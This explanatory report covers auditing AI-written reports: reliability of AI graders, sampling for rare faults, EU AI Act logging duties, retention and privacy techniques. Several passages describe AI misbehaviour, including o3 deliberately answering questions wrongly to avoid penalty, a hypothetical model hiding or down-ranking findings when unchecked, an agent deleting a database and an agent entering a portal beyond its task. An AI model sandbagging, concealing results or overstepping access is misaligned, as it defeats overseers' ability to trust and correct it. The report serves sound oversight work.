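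Even a good AI reader doesn't help if nobody receives its findings. Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's agent for ordering food and drink. In one batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects, while the automated check that decided whether a conversation passed had flagged none. But in a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI reader wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. It could score only three categories, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice", and the automated check didn't use those scores.

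AI readers do better on narrow questions. Dubois and colleagues' reader for refusals chose the correct label out of four in 99% of 400 samples. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), an AI reader and a person agreed on 96% of 941 decisions about whether agents had met specific criteria. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared AI readers with people on 200 cases and found strong agreement on which files an agent had read. The AI readers struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it had done in a long log.

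High agreement between an automatic detector and a human reviewer can also be misleading. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer compared a detector's labels with their own on whether agents had really verified their work. The reviewer's answer was no in 75 of 81 cases, so a detector that always answered no would have agreed 93% of the time. The detector's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.29, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. In a further check, human reviewers agreed with each other no better than the detector had agreed with the reviewer, so the question may have been too vague.

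Using several AI readers helps less if they share biases. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had four models identify the step at which an agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 models agreed with each other far more often than with the other two, so the four readers formed two groups with different biases. Readers can also agree while answering the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an AI reader that blamed an agent for false statements when the agent had only reported another agent's mistake.

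Small manual checks can catch gross errors of this sort. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person reviewed ten runs for each of three AI readers without seeing the readers' verdicts. Each set contained four flagged runs, three unflagged and three borderline. Ten cases, like ten seeded faults, are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. An audit team also has to keep using the same reader, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) did to keep its measurements on one scale. Otherwise, an update to the reader could look like a change in the model.

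### Rare acts and faults that look ordinary

Large samples can still miss rare behaviour. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of records and a reader detects a share *s* of the cases, the chance of finding none in *n* independent records is (1 − *fs*)ⁿ. Mohl and colleagues use this reasoning to calculate that ruling out a fault rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if the reader is a person who catches 80% of cases, and about 120 if the reader is an AI that catches half. To rule out a fault rate of one in 10,000, the same AI would need about 60,000 clean records.

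A single rare act, such as an agent deleting a customer's database, may matter more than any trend. Kirgis and colleagues suggest searching for such acts as broadly as possible and accepting many false alarms, because a person can quickly check whether a database is gone. The scanner team could likewise use code to list every omitted finding with the highest severity, then read them all.

A control chart also can't detect a fault that has been there from the start. If the model has always left out payroll servers, the omissions are part of the normal rate and the chart shows no change. It can also miss a slow change if the team keeps recalculating the normal rate from recent weeks.

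Misbehaviour is hardest to find when it resembles an ordinary mistake. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. Without seeing that reasoning, a reviewer would have taken the wrong answers for gaps in its knowledge. A model that deliberately ranked one important finding too low in every hundredth report would be even harder to catch, since people disagree about rankings anyway. An elusion test might count the omission, but it wouldn't show whether the model had misjudged the finding or hidden it.

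### From a pattern to a motive

The 24-to-6 split is good evidence that the supplier's name affects the model's choices, but a systematic pattern is not by itself evidence of intent, because several causes could produce it. The training data may have contained praise for the supplier's software, the supplier may have trained the model to favour its products, or the model may be pursuing an aim of its own. Even in the second case, the intent would belong to the supplier's staff, not the model.

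Written reasoning can help distinguish these explanations, though a model's account of its motives may be false or incomplete. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could compare the agents' reasoning with their messages to one another and their next actions. The team has much less to compare when it examines a single scanner call.

The team can run another experiment in which some prompts say that an analyst will check the omitted findings. If the skew disappears with those prompts, the model's choices depend on whether it has been told to expect a check. The warning may also simply make the model more careful, so other prompts should ask for extra care without mentioning a check. If only the mention of a check removes the skew, concealment becomes a more plausible explanation than carelessness. The team can act before it has the answer by removing the companies' names from the prompt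 and restoring them after the model has selected the findings.

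## What must be kept, and for how long?

The scanner team needed months of records, including everything the model had left out, to test whether the model disfavoured one supplier's software. The EU's main law on AI wouldn't require the team to keep any of these records, and data-protection law may require it to delete some.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells or runs it under its own name, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

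The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The European Commission's *Article 13* adds that the instructions for use must explain, where relevant, how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

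Two more articles require logs to be kept. Article 19, which the *Records guide* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, quotes in full, covers providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If an employer uses a recruitment tool through the provider's website, the provider may be the only one with logs to keep. Six months can also be too short for an applicant who is rejected in January and complains in September, because the employer may have lawfully deleted the logs by then.

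The Act does not require a record of each dropped output. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider must work out which events are relevant to the three purposes. One provider might decide that an invented job applicant is a sign of risk and log it, while another might log only crashes. The six-month rule applies to logs the system generates, so if a validator drops entries without logging them, the provider has no record of them to keep.

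Guidance on the Act goes further than its text. AESIA's guide, which isn't binding, lists 19 kinds of information a record can contain, including the model's version, the input data and the output. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, also suggests logging the changes that users make. Article 26 also requires human oversight, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams offer an organisational chart as proof of it. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisation that followed all three guides would have most of an audit record, but the Act requires much less.

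### Which reports are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, names biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. The annex also covers certain uses in policing and the courts.

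| Report | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of job applicants, or an assessment for promotion | Yes | Annex III covers recruitment and decisions about workers |
| Assessment of whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Annex III covers creditworthiness |
| Note of a medical consultation | Depends on the software | Plain transcription may not be a medical device, but software that suggests a diagnosis probably is |
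| Police report drafted from body-camera audio | Unclear | Annex III covers judging the reliability of evidence but doesn't mention drafting |
| Summary of published statistics | No | Annex III has no such purpose |
| The scanner team's report | No | The recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure |

A system used in an Annex III field can be exempt from the high-risk classification under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or only improves something a person has already finished. Software that corrects the grammar of a manager's completed appraisal would probably qualify. A system that profiles people does not. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation.

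Police reports are a difficult case because a vendor could argue that its tool only prepares a draft for an officer, even though the Arizona rulings depended on such drafts. California avoided this problem by writing SB 524 specifically for police reports.

### The dates moved in 2026

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used for the purposes in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the same two dates.

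Many systems will remain outside the rules for longer. A tool already on the market when the rules begin doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Providers of reporting tools often replace the underlying language model, and whether that counts as a significant design change will probably be disputed.

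The Act also requires organisations to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under Article 73, the provider normally has at most 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone has died. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An invented finding in a management report wouldn't meet this definition, but a recruitment tool that unlawfully rejected older applicants could.

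The 2026 regulation postponed all of Article 26, including the deployer's duty. It didn't postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't start until December 2027, so it will probably have little effect before then.

### The logging standards

Two standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final on 5 June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft, after a vote on an earlier draft scheduled for November 2025 to February 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). StandICT.eu's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists it as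 a final draft. prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, summarises the drafts as they stood in December 2025. Under the ISO/IEC 24970 draft, a system should keep logs during routine operation, during automatic checks and when people intervene. For errors, the log should include the code, message and severity, and what the software did next, such as retrying or using a fallback. These fields would suit the scanner team's retries and parsing failures, and the analyst's edits would count as interventions. But the draft prescribes no fixed format, so a provider could log F47 as an error with its own line, or log only that the automatic check had finished.

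The contents list of the European draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), follows the Act's three purposes. It lists requirements for choosing which events to log, continually reassessing that choice, and protecting the logs. As in the Act, the only part on a single type of system covers remote biometric identification.

A company doesn't have to use either standard, but following a European standard can bring a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume the company has met the corresponding duty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this takes effect only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

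CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to save time by letting delayed AI standards skip their final vote if the enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. If prEN 18229-1 takes this route, anyone who asked during the enquiry for a requirement to log dropped outputs will get an answer only in the second edition.

### An older rule for medicines

Medicine has had stricter rules on changes to records for decades. In 1997 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued Part 11, a regulation on the electronic records that the agency requires drug and device makers to keep. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of every operator action that creates, modifies or deletes such a record. It also states that "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", which in the scanner team's terms means keeping the "before" value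 as well as the "after" value.

Part 11 requires a company to keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to. Investigators in US drug trials generally have to keep their records until two years after the FDA approves the drug, which can be many years after they wrote them. Part 11's rule is a better model for AI-assisted reports than the AI Act's six months, because people can rely on a report, and dispute it, for as long as it exists.

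The rule covers what operators do to records, so it may not apply when a validator discards part of a model's response before anyone saves the response as an official record. In 2003, the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail requirement, although companies still had to follow the underlying record-keeping rules.

In one sector, finance, the AI Act relies on existing law for log-keeping. A bank with a high-risk AI system keeps the logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires.

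### Reasons to delete

An audit record can contain a lot of personal information. If finding F12 concerns a computer that the network lists as "anna-schmidt-laptop", the prompt contains an employee's name next to a security problem on her machine. The record also shows which entries the analyst deleted and how quickly, so an employer could use it to monitor the analyst. Audit records for medical notes or police reports are far more sensitive.

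The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, for only as long as it needs them. In many circumstances, people can also demand that it erase data about them. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. During that time, a deployer of a high-risk system can usually refuse to erase a log, because the GDPR makes an exception for data that the law requires an organisation to keep. After that, the deployer needs another reason to keep the log. The scanner team needs such a reason from the first day, because the Act doesn't require its records. Checking the validator and investigating faults are good reasons, but they justify keeping Anna Schmidt's name only if the checks depend on it.

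Model providers delete data too. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and some customers had contracts under which it kept none. Such a contract protects the customer's secrets, but it also means nobody else has a copy of the text. If the scanner team doesn't save the raw response when it arrives, the team can't recover it from the provider after an incident.

### When a court stops the deletion

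A lawsuit can suddenly override a deletion schedule. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers argued that OpenAI was deleting evidence of how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and data that privacy laws might require it to erase.

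OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The obligation to preserve new chats ended on 26 September, under an agreement that Wang approved in October, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

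According to OpenAI, the court's preservation order didn't affect its Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention contracts. For everyone else, the order overrode the company's promise to delete a chat within 30 days. An organisation that stores full prompts may therefore have to keep them longer than it planned and show them to an opponent in a lawsuit.

The 2026 regulation similarly lets the EU's AI Office order the operators it supervises to retain any data and documents it needs to check their compliance. AESIA's guide also advises organisations not to destroy records involved in legal proceedings without authorisation. The scanner team needs a way to suspend deletion for one report or group of reports. Otherwise, a dispute about a single report could force the team to keep everything.

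### Hashes in place of text

The simplest way to hold less personal data is to store a hash of each text and delete the text. An auditor can still use the hash to check whether a copy produced later matches the original, but if no copy survives, the hash can't be used to find out what the model wrote.

Hashes also hide short or predictable text poorly. The scanner has only four severity levels, so anyone who sees the hash of F12's severity can hash all four words and look for the match. An identifier of the form F00 to F99 takes at most 100 attempts. Even a telephone number with nine unknown digits has only a billion possibilities, and a single graphics card can calculate billions of hashes per second.

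The usual remedy is to add a long random string, called a salt, to each value before hashing it, so that someone without the salt can't test guesses. The team has to store the salts separately and protect them as carefully as the text, because anyone who obtains them can start guessing again. Using a different salt each time also prevents the team from seeing that an invented identifier such as F47 recurs, because its hash is different in every record. A single secret key for all the records would make those repetitions visible, but it would also reveal which records concern the same person.

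If the team hashes the whole response at once, the text will no longer match the hash if Anna Schmidt's name is later removed. The team can instead hash each of the 12 entries separately, with its own salt, and combine the results in a hash tree. It can then delete the text of one entry, keep that entry's hash, and still prove that the other 11 are unchanged.

### Redaction

Redaction removes or replaces the personal details and keeps the rest. It preserves much more of the evidence than hashing does, but sometimes it removes a detail that is needed as evidence. Suppose the model wrote "anna-schmitt-laptop" instead of "anna-schmidt-laptop", and a technician went to the wrong person because of the report. If the software replaced both names with "[NAME]", the record would no longer show the model's mistake. Replacing them with "computer 17" and "computer 18" would preserve the difference without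 revealing either name, as long as the same computer always gets the same number.

Automatic redaction also misses identifying details. A finding about "the only laptop in the Oslo office" contains no name, yet everyone in the company may know whose it is. Removing too much makes the model's behaviour harder to check. If the team deleted the names of software companies from its prompts, it could no longer test whether the model treated one supplier differently. If it reran a redacted prompt to investigate a fault, the model would be responding to a different text from the original.

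The software should hash the original response, with a salt, before redacting it, so that someone can still check a full copy from another source against the hash. If it redacts the response first, the hash proves only that nobody has changed the redacted version.

### Encryption with deletable keys

Erasure is particularly awkward for a tamper-evident log because the log is designed to expose deletions. One way round this is to encrypt the text of each call with a separate key and calculate the hash chain from the encrypted version. To erase a call's text, the team destroys its key. The encrypted data remain, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read the text.

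Destroying the key works only if no copy of it survives, for example in a backup, and no readable copy of the text exists elsewhere, such as in a programmer's debugging file. If each call has a single key, erasing Anna Schmidt's details also destroys the other 39 findings in the prompt. Using one key per finding would avoid that, but the team would have 40 times as many keys to manage. A data-protection authority might also regard the remaining encrypted text as personal data if there were any realistic chance of recovering the key.

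A manager could also hide an embarrassing response by destroying its key and calling this a privacy measure. The software should therefore log the destruction of every key, with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. These entries also let an auditor distinguish a scheduled deletion from a missing record. AESIA's guide recommends that organisations authorise and document all destruction of records.

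### Restricted access

A team can also keep the full text but let very few people read it. AESIA's guide recommends logging who opened a record, when, from where and with what permission. If an analyst looks up a colleague in the records, the access log will show it.

This preserves all the evidence, but the organisation holds just as much personal data as before. A court could still order the text to be disclosed, and an intruder who gets past the controls could still read it. Restrictions can also delay an investigation, as Anthropic found when its engineers were tracing the faults in Claude. The team can reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand who may approve access during an incident.

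### Full text for months, codes for years

Most organisations will probably combine these methods, keeping the full text for a short period and a smaller record for much longer. A smaller record made up only of reason codes would take up little space and contain almost nothing about people, but it could miss faulty reports. Two of the three faulty reports in the F43 incident had no code, because the validator had accepted their invented entries.

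If the team also keeps the identifiers of the 40 provided items and the 12 returned entries, it can still repeat, years later, the search that uncovered F43. Once the team has deleted the scan that describes F43, nobody can learn anything about Anna Schmidt from that identifier. The severities before and after each change are worth keeping for the same reason. The table applies when the team has deleted everything except what the first column lists.

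| What the team still has | How often did the model invent an identifier? | Did the model exaggerate a risk in its wording? | Can the team run the same prompt again? | Is a copy of the response genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salted hashes and the salts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Redacted text and a hash of the original, with its salt | Yes | Usually | Only approximately | Yes |
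| Encrypted text after the key is gone | No | No | No | No |
| Reason codes | Only the cases the validator caught | No | No | No |
| Reason codes and identifiers | Yes | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the first column of answers also depends on the redaction having left the identifiers unchanged. The last answer in the fourth row becomes "yes" if the team also keeps a salted hash of the readable text.

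The team could keep the full text of a random 5% of calls for longer, so that it can study the model's wording later. Such a sample is useful for estimating how often faults occur but poor for finding particular ones. If three reports contain an invented finding, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

How long to keep the full text depends mainly on how long faults go unnoticed. The manager asked about F43 within nine days, so a month would have been enough. The OpenAI agent's entry into the Australian portal went unnoticed for about eight weeks, by which time a 30-day schedule would have deleted the records that revealed it. Six months seems a sensible starting point for the scanner team, which can adjust it after logging how long its own faults go unnoticed. The team can keep the codes and identifiers for as long as anyone might rely on the report,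 with a staff number in place of the analyst's name.
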